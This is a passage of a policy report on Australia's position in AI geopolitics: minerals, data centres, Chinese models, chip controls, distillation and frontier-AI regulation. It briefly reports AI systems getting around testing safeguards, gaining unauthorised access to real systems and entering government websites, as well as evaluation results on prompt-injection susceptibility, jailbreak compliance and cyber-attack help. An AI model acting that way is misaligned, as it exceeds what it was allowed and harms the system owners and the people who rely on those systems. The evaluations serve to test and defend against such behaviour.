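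### How much bargaining power is in gallium?

Merchant counts something as a bargaining asset if the AI supply chain needs it, the United States cannot engineer a way around it, and few other places supply it. Gallium is a good test case because the numbers are small and one decision in Western Australia could change them.

Gallium occurs in tiny amounts in bauxite, the ore of aluminium. Alcoa, an American company, processes bauxite at Wagerup and could extract gallium there as a by-product. China produces 98% of the world's primary gallium, meaning newly extracted metal. Other countries do about half of the later purification, but mostly on Chinese gallium, so a Chinese export ban would affect their refineries. A supplier is independent of China only if it controls both extraction and purification.

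Merchant projects that Australia will have about 32% of this independent supply in 2028–29, rising to about 55% if Alcoa adds a plant at Pinjarra. Wagerup's full capacity is 100 tonnes a year. Dividing that by 0.32 gives a total of about 312 tonnes, of which other countries would produce 212. For Pinjarra to raise the Australian share to 55%, it would have to add x tonnes, where:

(100 + x) / (312 + x) = 0.55

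The answer is about 160 tonnes, which makes Pinjarra a larger project than Wagerup. The same arithmetic shows how easily the shares could move:

| Scenario | Australian output (tonnes) | Other non-Chinese output (tonnes) | Australian share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wagerup at full capacity | 100 | 212 | 32% |
| Wagerup stays at its first phase | 60 | 212 | 22% |
| Wagerup and Pinjarra at full capacity | 260 | 212 | 55% |
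| Wagerup at full capacity, others at half | 100 | 106 | 49% |

Merchant states that her percentages assume every announced plant opens on time and runs at full capacity, which is generous. Albanese's office said Wagerup could provide up to 10% of world gallium supply, which implies a world total of around 1,000 tonnes. On that total, producers independent of China make only about 20 tonnes today and would have to increase their output roughly fifteenfold within a few years. Delays elsewhere would raise Australia's share, as the last row shows, but the United States would still be short of gallium.

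Gallium passes the first part of the test with a qualification. The main processors in AI data centres are made of silicon, and gallium matters more in power electronics, optical connections and military radar, so a shortage would hurt AI partly through the equipment around the processors. Gallium only partly passes the second part of the test. Merchant sees no engineering substitute at the necessary scale in the near term, but a government can stockpile it. A thousand tonnes would take up less than 200 cubic metres, about the volume of a small house, so the United States could build up several years' supply if it started while gallium was available.

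On scarcity, Merchant considers 32% too little for real bargaining power and 55% enough. Ownership complicates this, because Alcoa runs the plants and the US government is taking a stake in Wagerup and has a right to buy some of the metal. Australia can't get much in return for gallium that Washington already has a contract to buy. It should have more influence over Pinjarra, where decisions are still to be made. Both the Western Australian and federal environment ministers must give environmental approval for the Huntly mine, which would supply the project's bauxite. The project then needs a feasibility study and a decision to invest.

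Merchant wants the ministers to treat the Huntly approval as a strategic priority. But if the aim is better access to AI, Australia should decide what it wants in return before it commits its own money to the second plant. The environmental decision should still depend on the mine's merits, since people in Western Australia would bear the damage whatever Washington offered.

Australia may have a stronger position in neodymium and praseodymium, two rare earths used in powerful magnets. Merchant projects that Australian-owned or Australian-sourced production will account for about 68% of supply outside China in 2030, and she thinks these are the only minerals that will be scarce enough without further investment. The projected share for the heavier rare earths dysprosium and terbium is around 40%, excluding a major Australian producer that doesn't publish its output. Australia's projected share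 of refined lithium is only about 14%, while Chile and Argentina together have 62%.

### Data centres as a bargaining asset

Companies announced more than $100 billion of investment in Australian data centres between 2023 and 2025, according to the Lowy Institute. The institute also ranks Australia second in the world, after the United States, as a destination for such investment in 2024. The $100 billion figure is presumably in Australian dollars. It is several times what the big American cloud companies have disclosed, probably because it includes other developers and projects that may never be built.

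The Lowy Institute wants Australia to use this position because it fears that other countries will see Australia only as a source of minerals. Trade minister Don Farrell has encouraged that view by describing the country's role in terms of minerals "the world is going to need". SLDinfo's *Australia and Pax Silica* (2026) similarly recommends that Australia concentrate on a few fields where it could become indispensable, including minerals processing and energy for computing.

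Most Australian data centres will handle inference, which is critical to AI companies but easy to place elsewhere. India and Japan have attracted larger American commitments than Australia, and Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand also host large centres. If Australia demanded too much, a company could serve many of its Asian customers from another country, though responses would be slightly slower. Inference hosting therefore fails the scarcity part of Merchant's test, even though Australians benefit from having it nearby.

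Ownership also limits what Australia can gain from hosting data centres. NEXTDC, an Australian company, has a A$7 billion partnership with OpenAI. NEXTDC owns the data centre, but the models run through Microsoft's cloud.

Merchant thinks hosting the training of frontier models would be much more valuable. A training run needs a very large, reliable supply of electricity in one place, and the United States has to trust the host with a model whose dangerous abilities may appear before anyone has tested it. Britain has expensive electricity and little spare land, and New Zealand has limited generating capacity, which leaves Canada as Australia's main rival within Five Eyes. Australia also requires data centre operators to report security incidents and can intervene in serious ones, whereas American expectations are largely voluntary.

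The last advantage might worry an American developer, because an Australian government that can enter a data centre in an emergency could use the same power during a dispute. Merchant accepts that the United States would need confidence that this wouldn't happen. A developer would also need clarity about Australian copyright law before training there on Australian material.

Training sites could pass the scarcity test, but Merchant's argument that they do relies heavily on trust within the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates have plentiful energy and capital, and both signed the San Francisco Declaration alongside Australia. Washington seems willing to work with countries outside the alliance when they have something it needs. American companies may also find ways to generate more power at home.

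Merchant expects early decisions about training sites to last for decades. That is reasonable for power lines, substations and buildings, but doubtful for chips, because owners replace them every few years and could install the new ones elsewhere. Hosting the chips also wouldn't guarantee access to the models trained on them. A model trained in Australia would still belong to an American company, which would have to obey another order like the one in June.

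### Do these assets buy access to AI?

The case for saying yes is that the United States favours partners who control things it needs. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* reads American policy as favouring allies that have strategic bottlenecks, dominant companies or concentrations of critical capability. Merchant's strategy of becoming indispensable fits that reading. India is an encouraging but imperfect example. Carnegie Endowment (2026) recounts that the Biden administration proposed restricting India's access to advanced chips in January 2025, and that a year later India was joining Pax Silica, whose members hope to share the whole range of AI technology. However, the Trump administration had already dropped the chip rule in May 2025, before Pax Silica existed. Australia had less to gain from the change because it was never in the restricted group.

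Critics argue that the United States gets most of the benefit from these texts. The Carnegie Endowment describes Pax Silica as the front end of an effort to spread American technology and contain Chinese alternatives. American officials are fairly open about this aim. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who leads the initiative, said in a Hudson Institute speech that the United States must make American-led systems "the global default". He also accused the initiative's opponents of using dependency "as a leash". Australians who lost access to Anthropic's models in June could fairly make the same complaint.

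Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, calls the declaration's ten signatories an "exclusive small circle" and predicts that excluding China will raise costs, slow innovation and lose their companies customers. It is right about costs. Chinese refineries are cheaper, which is why Australia needs a price guarantee. But the commentary's appeal for open cooperation is hard to reconcile with China's own ban on gallium exports, which gives the countries it affected good reason to pay more for a second supplier.

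The agreements have value for Australia despite the American aims behind them. The United States and Japan are helping to pay for a plant that Australia wanted, and the mineral producers will gain customers even if AI access never improves. The critics have a stronger case about access. Australia had already signed the minerals framework and the Pax Silica Declaration when the June order came, and neither brought it an exemption. The order applied to all foreigners alike, so by itself it doesn't show how Washington would rank its allies, but the first organisations to regain access to Mythos 5 were all American.

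Australia's assets have so far brought it investment and a place in negotiations. They may bring more if Australia links them to specific terms while it still has decisions to make. Washington would value support for Pinjarra and fast approval for training sites most before construction starts, so a government that wanted a guaranteed place in the first release of new models would have to ask for it then.

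## Responding to Chinese AI

Australia and the United States both worry about Chinese AI, but their policies closely match only in keeping DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, off government devices. The US government also tests Chinese models, limits the chips China can buy and accuses Chinese companies of copying American models. Australia has published no tests, had no part in deciding the chip rules and did not sign the accusation. Part of the reason is that Australia has far fewer specialists. It also trades more with China than with any other country and has no leading AI companies to protect.

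### Bans on DeepSeek

On 4 February 2025, about two weeks after DeepSeek released its R1 model, the Australian government ordered its agencies to block the company's products, apps and web services and remove any they already had. Home Affairs secretary Stephanie Foster acted on advice from the security agencies, according to InnovationAus' *DeepSeek banned from Australian government devices*. Her reason was that DeepSeek collects a great deal of data, which a foreign government could demand outside the normal legal process.

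The federal DeepSeek order was one of several restrictions on specific foreign products, rather than a policy on Chinese AI as such. The Department of Home Affairs' *Protective Security Directions under the PSPF* lists it beside a 2023 restriction on TikTok and a ban on the Russian security company Kaspersky, which came 17 days after the DeepSeek order. Several states copied the federal order with small differences. The South Australian Government's *SACSF Ruling 4* does not cover personal devices, for example, and Queensland replaced its DeepSeek policy within the month with a wider one on restricted applications.

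American federal agencies and states have restricted DeepSeek too, but members of Congress have a broader worry that the country will come to depend on Chinese AI. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a November 2026 report written with the House's select committee on China, compares Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a US$5 billion programme to replace it. The committees think AI would be harder to remove, because a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and sell it inside another product.

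That is also the weak point in the Australian ban. Foster's objection applies to DeepSeek's own app, which sends data to the company, but not to an open-weight DeepSeek model running on an Australian server with no connection to China. Information Age's *'Sovereign' Australian AI uses part of China's DeepSeek model* (2026) reports that an Australian company, Trellis Data, built part of its "sovereign" model from DeepSeek's. The Victorian Government's *Administrative Guideline* covers anything DeepSeek supplies "directly or indirectly", which might include such a product. The DeepSeek orders don't cover models from other Chinese companies, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi and Z.ai's GLM, and the WA Government (2025) told its agencies that its order did not extend to other AI products.

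Businesses in both countries are using more Chinese AI. *综述丨中国人工智能模型在澳受关注* (Qi and Liang, 2026), a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, describes Relevance AI, a Sydney start-up that builds agents for companies such as Canva and KPMG. Open-weight models handled about 5–7.5% of the start-up's traffic at the start of 2026 and 20–25% by August, and it is moving more work to models from Z.ai and DeepSeek. Xinhua has an interest in reporting good news about Chinese technology, but the House committees found the same trend in the United States, where they questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and the developer of the coding tool Cursor.

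Neither government's bans address much of this risk. A rule based on where a model runs and what it can access would cover more of it than a list of companies. An agency could then treat a Chinese model that summarises public documents on an isolated server very differently from one that writes code for a power grid.

### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

CAISI has tested Chinese models since 2025, when President Trump directed it to in his AI Action Plan. Its first evaluation, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 sets of tasks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. CAISI also found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. With a common jailbreak,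 the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

Later tests estimated how far behind the Chinese developers were. CAISI borrows a method from school examinations, in which each model *i* has an ability θ and each task *j* a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI estimates the models' abilities from all the results at once, then converts them to a scale on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. In CAISI (2026), an evaluation published in May, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That 460-point gap means about 14 times the odds, so on a task that DeepSeek V4 solved half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 level with GPT-5, an American model released about eight months earlier.

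A single figure hides large differences between subjects, as these scores from the May and July evaluations show:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench: rewriting software in another language | 44% | 42% | 78% | 80% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond: hacking puzzles | 32% | 39% | 71% | 66% |
| PUMaC 2024: advanced school mathematics | 96% | 96% | 96% | 98% |

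The Chinese models matched the American ones in mathematics, where the test was too easy to separate them. They did much worse on PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, so developers can't train their models on its questions. The size of the measured gap depends heavily on the choice of tests. By DeepSeek's own results, V4 was only about two months behind.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found a shorter gap. When Z.ai released the model in June, its overall ability was similar to that of an American model from the previous December, and its cyber ability was similar to that of one from February. GLM-5.2 also weakens the case that Chinese models are easy to hijack. None of the public hijacking attacks CAISI tried worked on it, although the American closed models tested resisted attacks tailored to each model for longer. Some of its safeguards were still poor. In ten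 practical tasks, it never refused to help develop a working cyber attack, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

The cost comparison has changed too. In 2025, CAISI reported that one American model was 35% cheaper on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. By May 2026, DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven tests. A government that still relies on the 2025 findings would be wrong about cost, the main reason companies choose these models.

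In July, CAISI and UK AISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together. Kimi K3 scored 32% on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The top American models averaged 76%, according to the *South China Morning Post* article *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Kimi K3 also completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network once in ten attempts, reaching step 17 on average. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) cautions that the network had no defenders, that the estimate of Kimi K3's cyber ability came from a single set of tasks, and that the testers had switched off some safeguards on the American models that ordinary users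 face.

CAISI's political position is another reason for caution. It is part of the Commerce Department, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the first evaluation by declaring that "American AI dominates", which could make foreigners less willing to trust the results. CAISI's methods look sound, though. It chose its tests for DeepSeek V4 before seeing the results and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check its setup. It also published findings favorable to Z.ai.

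Outside tests are especially useful because Chinese developers publish few of their own safety results. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models from nine Chinese companies. Only 31 had a published safety result for that specific model, and nine of those models had one by launch. The companies may have tested others privately.

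### How long the American lead lasts

The House committees argue that the idea of a safe six-month American lead "no longer holds" in cyber security. Their main evidence is that, in September 2026, an American developer rated Z.ai's newest open model about equal to Mythos Preview at building cyber attacks. Mythos Preview was then five months old, so the lead in this example was roughly the usual length. But a model five months behind is now more dangerous than it used to be. Anyone can download Z.ai's model and strip out its safeguards for a few thousand dollars.

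More recent tests support this reading. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that in October the security firm Irregular found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once, the firm's best result for an open model. On 8 December the British institute, AISI, published *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November, four to five months after Mythos 5. The institute thinks the gap has broadly held since July, when it estimated four to seven months.

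For Australia, the lag works as a crude warning system. Abigail Bradshaw, the head of ASD, told a Canberra summit in September that the country has no formal one for AI threats, according to Xinhua's *Australia missing early warning system for AI threats* (2026). Once an American company restricts a model because of its hacking ability, Australian hospitals and utilities have perhaps four to seven months before criminals can download something similar. That is enough time to install updates but probably not to replace old systems.

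### Australian testing

Australia does not appear to have published any test of a Chinese model or cited CAISI's results in a government decision of its own. Its DeepSeek ban came almost eight months before CAISI's first results. It is quite possible that ASD has run a confidential test.

Australia's AI Safety Institute could test GLM-5.2 as CAISI did, by downloading the weights from a public website and running them on rented servers, whereas lack of access is an obstacle to testing unreleased American models. Some of CAISI's tests are also public, including the hacking puzzles. Repeating the whole programme would waste a small budget, but an Australian version of the test for Chinese Communist Party talking points would be worthwhile. CAISI reported in December 2025 that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of these talking points when questioned in Chinese and 7% when questioned in English,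 so an English-only test would miss most of the agreement. The project would also build on the multilingual testing Australia has already done with the International Network.

### Chip controls

American rules have treated Australia and China very differently, but neither country's treatment has been stable. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a chip rule that left Australia out of the restricted group. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, but separate controls on China remained.

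The Trump administration then loosened restrictions on chip sales to China. In May 2026 the Commerce Department approved about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each, or roughly 750,000 in all. Muhammad Amir writes in a commentary for the Australian Institute of International Affairs that none had shipped, because Beijing advised the companies against buying. About a month after the approvals, the Commerce Department cut Australians off from Anthropic's two newest models. These decisions show that being an ally is only one of the things the department considers. They don't prove that Washington trusts Alibaba more than the Australian Signals Directorate, because they involved different products and dangers.

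The United States tightened its rules again on 19 November 2026, when it began requiring a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains. Chinese developers had been renting access abroad to chips they couldn't import. The new rule affects Australia more directly than earlier controls on China did, because an Australian data centre with American chips and a large Chinese customer could now need American permission.

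Australia took no part in these decisions and has apparently not publicly endorsed the November rule. However, four days before the rule took effect, it signed the San Francisco Declaration, which promises stronger enforcement of technology controls, and this suggests sympathy with the rule's aim. Amir's proposed bloc of middle powers could agree on a common position on such chips, which would at least give Washington an Australian view to consider.

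Whether the controls work depends on their purpose. The historian Chris Miller, quoted in Fortune (2026), argues that they have significantly slowed China's chipmaking. But USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), written for a commission that advises Congress on China, finds that the gap between the two countries' models "narrowed dramatically in 2025". Both can be true because Chinese developers with fewer chips have put more effort into open models and rapid adoption, though the report leaves open whether they chose that approach or had to take it. American agencies believe Chinese developers also made up the difference by copying.

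### The distillation dispute

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers commonly distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In September 2026 three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models without permission and on an industrial scale. Their joint advisory names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and describes the campaigns as the core of the companies' strategy.

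In the alleged method, a company buys premium subscriptions in bulk or goes through "transfer stations", grey-market services that hide where a request comes from. It sends millions of questions to Claude, GPT, Gemini or Grok, and tries to obtain the model's reasoning as well as its answers. If one route is blocked, software switches to another. The company then checks the answers for signs of tampering and trains its own model on the good ones.

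The accusation is plausible and very detailed, but some of the details don't fit together. The agencies list 12 American models that they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. One of them is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, about seven months after R1. The agencies may have meant later updates to R1 and V3. They also allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 was public for only about 18 days before Kimi K3 came out on 16 July. If the agencies are right, distillation can improve a model within weeks, and a developer that takes a month to detect it will be too late to prevent that.

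The advisory calls for a response that includes "allied nations", but no Australian agency signed it and no Australian statement on it is known. ASD does join the United States in accusing China of hacking. iTnews' *ASD joins seven-nation alert as US seizes Chinese hacking firm's tools* describes one case, involving a group linked to the Chinese government that ran a portal for stolen email access.

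The most likely explanation is that the harm falls on different people. Chinese hackers steal Australians' emails, whereas distillation mainly harms American AI companies and gives Australian businesses cheaper models. ASD may also have lacked its own evidence, since the records belong to the American companies. Australia still has some reason to care about distillation, because it makes dangerous abilities freely available sooner.

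Australia should also care about one of the proposed remedies, the agencies' advice that American developers "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers. An Australian university that sends an unusual number of similar questions through a third-party service might be mistaken for a distiller and get worse answers without knowing it. Before endorsing the advisory, Australia could reasonably ask how a customer would discover and correct such a mistake.

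### What each government wants

The United States government wants to lead the world in AI. President Trump told reporters in July 2026 that America must be "the No 1 superpower in artificial intelligence" (quoted in Greminger, 2026, *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*). In his statement on DeepSeek, Lutnick called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

Australian ministers describe a different aim. At the September summit, Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, rejected leaving AI's rules to companies and said he was also "not in favor of leaving it to the superpowers", which include Australia's ally, the United States.

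Trade gives Australia a reason to be careful. China is its largest trading partner, so a dispute with Beijing could hurt exporters who have nothing to do with AI. The United States also trades heavily with China, but it has a much larger economy and more ways to retaliate.

### Should democracies race?

On a visit to Canberra in 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for staying ahead in AI to "make sure democracies continue to have the upper hand" over autocracies militarily, according to Libatique in *Australia gets AI tool too dangerous for public release*. The argument is that AI will decide military strength, so a dictatorship with the best models could coerce everyone else. The spread of AI cyber abilities gives this argument some support. For about five months after Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, its selected partners could repair software before anyone could download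 a comparable Chinese model. If China had been ahead, its government would have decided who got that time to make repairs.

But the argument treats democracies as a single group, and the American lead did not help Australians whom Washington had shut out. Amodei also runs a company that benefits when governments see AI as a contest. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the influence of this idea to a 2021 national commission that was led by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and included many members from industry. To his credit, Amodei called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down and let outside evaluators check its safety measures.

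The opposing argument is that racing makes accidents more likely. A laboratory that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a laboratory that reports a failure suffers the consequences while its rivals learn from it. *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* (Capri, 2026) calls the military race a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries would be safer with restraint but each speeds up for fear of the other.

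Whether that is the right model depends on how each government ranks the four outcomes, scored here from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). In a prisoner's dilemma, racing alone scores 4, joint restraint 3, joint racing 2 and holding back alone 1. Each side then does better by racing, whatever the other does, so an agreement needs penalties for breaking it. If joint restraint instead scores 4 and racing alone 3, each side would prefer to hold back as long as it was confident that the other would too, and reliable monitoring could be enough to sustain an agreement.

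Trump's belief that whoever wins the race will "win, period" implies the first ranking. Someone who thinks a country racing alone could lose control of its own AI would choose the second. Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology executive, goes further in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin* by rejecting the claim that China would keep racing if the United States slowed down. Nobody outside Beijing can be sure what China would do, which is a good reason for monitoring under either ranking.

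Washington and Beijing could cooperate on a few dangers without settling any of this. University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026), by Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du, argues that the United States need not trust China, share its models or slow down to cooperate. Both countries would benefit from containing an AI-driven cyber incident before it spreads through software they both use. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping set a small precedent in November 2024, when they agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan, Biden's former adviser, recalls the agreement in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026).

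The next step could be to share ways of testing for dangerous abilities, but a good test for whether a model can design a pathogen may help someone build a model that can. The Carnegie Endowment proposes sharing techniques that add much more safety than capability, for example, one that would make a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. Nobody can measure either quantity that precisely today, but the principle would still rule out the worst cases. Incident reporting seems easier to start with, because a warning that an agent has escaped and is attacking a particular kind of server reveals very little about how to build such an agent.

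Narrow cooperation suits Australia better than the other two positions. It doesn't require the government to oppose American controls, and as a middle-sized country that runs both American and Chinese software, Australia would be among the first to benefit from a warning.

### Could Australia verify an AI agreement?

In September 2026 the Lowy Institute published a proposal for a larger Australian role. An agreement to slow AI might, for example, cap the computing power used to train a new model. Each country would need to know that the others were complying, and Australia could help develop ways to check this. Australia has no frontier developers, so it would have no company to favour and little use for a rival's secrets.

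The model is the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests. When negotiations stalled because a single country could block the text, Australia took the draft to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it. Australia now hosts 21 of the treaty's monitoring facilities, the third most of any country, and has a government office that works on verification. Researchers could test new verification methods at Australia's 160 data centres and the 90 more in development. One early idea is to monitor electricity use, since training an AI model seems to produce a different pattern from other computing.

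The proposal concedes that Beijing and Washington are unlikely to trust a US ally equally, but it probably understates the problem. Australia belongs to Five Eyes, hosts American intelligence facilities, bans DeepSeek from government devices and signs declarations on AI supply chains that leave China out. Merchant's proposed Five Eyes testing role would deepen Beijing's distrust.

The test-ban precedent suggests a way around this. Monitoring stations send their data to an international organisation that shares it with member states, so China doesn't have to trust Australia's judgement about a suspicious tremor. Australia could play a similar part in AI by developing measuring equipment, publishing how it works so that Chinese engineers can examine it, and supplying some staff for a multilateral body. Singapore or Switzerland would be a better choice to lead inspections.

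The same precedent is also a reason to keep expectations modest. The test-ban treaty has never entered into force, partly because the United States and China have signed but not ratified it. Its monitoring network works anyway, so research on AI verification could be worthwhile even before there is an agreement to verify. But Australia would lose its main qualification under the proposal if it attracted American companies to train frontier models on its territory, because it would then have secrets to protect and customers to please.

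## AI rules and international declarations

Neither the United States nor Australia has a national law that requires developers to test frontier models before releasing them, but the two governments' public positions differ. On 21 September 2026, Australia's prime minister joined a call for mandatory testing and a possible international institution to oversee AI. Eight days later, Donald Trump signed an accord that leaves American companies to police themselves.

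### American rules

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It lets the US government examine powerful models early if their developers agree. The procedure in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) has three steps:

1. The National Security Agency uses classified tests to measure a model's cyber abilities, and the agency's director decides whether it counts as a "covered frontier model".
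2. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer that offered the government only a weekend would still meet the terms. The threshold depends only on cyber abilities, so a model that was unusually good at helping to design a pathogen but poor at hacking would not qualify, although CAISI might examine it under its own voluntary agreements with developers.

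Trump had refused to sign an earlier version on 21 May, telling reporters he didn't want to get in the way of the American lead over China. PBS reported that the review period in the final order was shorter than some in the industry had expected.

The order does bind federal agencies. It gave them 30 days to start strengthening their cyber defences and directed the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to help hospitals, banks and utilities get suitable AI tools. It also rules out using the early access scheme as the basis for a compulsory licence for developers.

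However, the order leaves government departments' existing legal powers intact. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used its export powers to bar foreigners from using two Anthropic models. So although the scheme is voluntary, the US government can still stop a company from offering a model to most of the world.

The second part of the American approach is the accord of 29 September. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) gives its title as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence" and lists the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft, which has an MoU with the Australian government, was not among them.

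The companies agreed to set up strong internal controls, hire an independent external auditor to check that the controls work, and have a board committee at each company review the auditor's reports. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) adds that the standards include protection against models unintentionally getting into systems. This protection would have been relevant to Australia in June, when OpenAI's models entered its government websites.

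Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. They note that the companies were already doing some of what they agreed to, or had promised to. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that the country should put so much faith in self-policing. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, wanted legal liability and regulation instead.

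An external audit could still be useful. If an auditor found that a company was not monitoring some of its training runs, the board would have a written warning that was hard to ignore. But an audit of controls does not test the model itself, so a company could follow its procedures perfectly and still release something dangerous because the procedures were too weak.

In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball concludes that the United States is staying with self-regulation, which is truer of the White House than of the country as a whole. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes that California and New York have passed laws on frontier models. California's law, for example, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state.

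These state laws may not last. A bipartisan draft in Congress would temporarily override some of them, and the Justice Department has joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms. Congress might also replace them with something stronger. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a bill that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. If that bill passed, American law would be stricter than anything Australia has proposed for model developers. According to the accord, "it may make sense to codify" its steps over time.

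### Australian rules

In September 2024, the Australian government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, including testing, human oversight and record-keeping. The National AI Plan of December 2025 dropped them as a separate set of legal duties and relied on existing laws instead.

The Australian government took up binding rules again in July 2026, though for a different purpose. In a speech at the University of Sydney, *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese announced a set of "Australian Standards for AI", and he created the Office of AI to coordinate their design. The government had published expectations for large data centres in March, and the standards would turn these into a mandatory national framework. Albanese planned to seek agreement from state and territory leaders in August and introduce a bill early in 2027.

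A company building a large data centre would have to:

- pay for new power supply and its full share of the grid connection;
- put at least as much energy into the grid as it takes out;
- use as little water as it can and pay for any extra water infrastructure.

The energy rule could be expensive. A data centre that draws a constant 100 megawatts uses 876,000 megawatt-hours a year. A solar farm in a sunny place produces about a quarter of its maximum output on average, so the company would need roughly 400 megawatts of solar panels to match that use. Albanese did not specify the period over which generation and use must balance. If it is a year, the company could sell solar power by day and buy other power at night, but if it is an hour, it would also need large batteries or another source of power after dark.

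Trump faces similar public opposition to data centres in the United States, but he has responded with promises. He said the technology executives had agreed to give local schools more money or take steps to reduce energy costs. He also suggested that continued opposition would force data centres to "go overseas or other locations", which could include Australia. Albanese is betting that clear rules and faster approvals will attract more companies than the extra costs drive away. This is plausible while American sites wait years for a grid connection, but it depends on Australian approvals becoming faster.

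Albanese also promised that Australian law would give writers, musicians and journalists control over the use of their work to train AI, including the price of that use. He called anything less "theft". Of the planned rules, this one is probably the most likely to cause a dispute with American developers, because it affects how they build models as well as where they put their computers.

In his speech, he proposed no comparable duty to test models. He said Australia "can set the terms" because AI needs its land, energy and computing power. This argument is much stronger for buildings than for models. A company must accept Australia's conditions to have a site there, but if it disliked an Australian testing rule, it could withhold its newest model from Australia and still sell it almost everywhere else.

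The OpenAI intrusion then returned model safety to Australian policy, with a planned AI safety regulator and possible compulsory incident reports. Information Age's *Albanese backs global push for tighter AI safeguards* (2026) also reported in September that the government was developing legislation on AI risks, alongside a draft "digital duty of care" for social media companies. The government has moved some way back towards the approach it dropped in 2025, but there is no law yet.

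### What is binding now

| Measure | Country | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| Early access under the June 2026 order | US | No developer; the scheme is voluntary |
| White House accord | US | The six companies, as a moral commitment only |
| Export controls on models | US | Any developer that Commerce orders to get a licence |
| Frontier model laws in California and New York | US | Developers those laws cover, unless Congress overrides them |
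| Privacy, consumer and other existing laws | Australia | Companies doing business in Australia |
| Data centre expectations of March 2026 | Australia | Nobody by law until Parliament acts |
| Australian Standards for AI | Australia | Nobody yet; the bill is due in early 2027 |
| Compulsory incident reports | Australia | Nobody yet; the government is considering them |

Australia's Albanese government wants mandatory testing and has more ambitious plans for regulation than the US government, but it has no known power to demand a test. The US government currently has more control over frontier models because their developers are American. Although it calls its approach voluntary, it has blocked foreigners' access to a released model.

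### The September 2026 call

Leaders from Europe, Africa, Asia, the Middle East, Canada and Australia published a joint statement on 21 September, as the United Nations General Assembly gathered in New York. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists signatures from 20 countries and the European Commission. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counts 21 countries, possibly because two Finnish leaders signed. The United States, China, Britain, France and Japan were not among the signatories. The statement remains open to others.

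The leaders wrote that AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. They made one request each to companies, governments and members of the UN.

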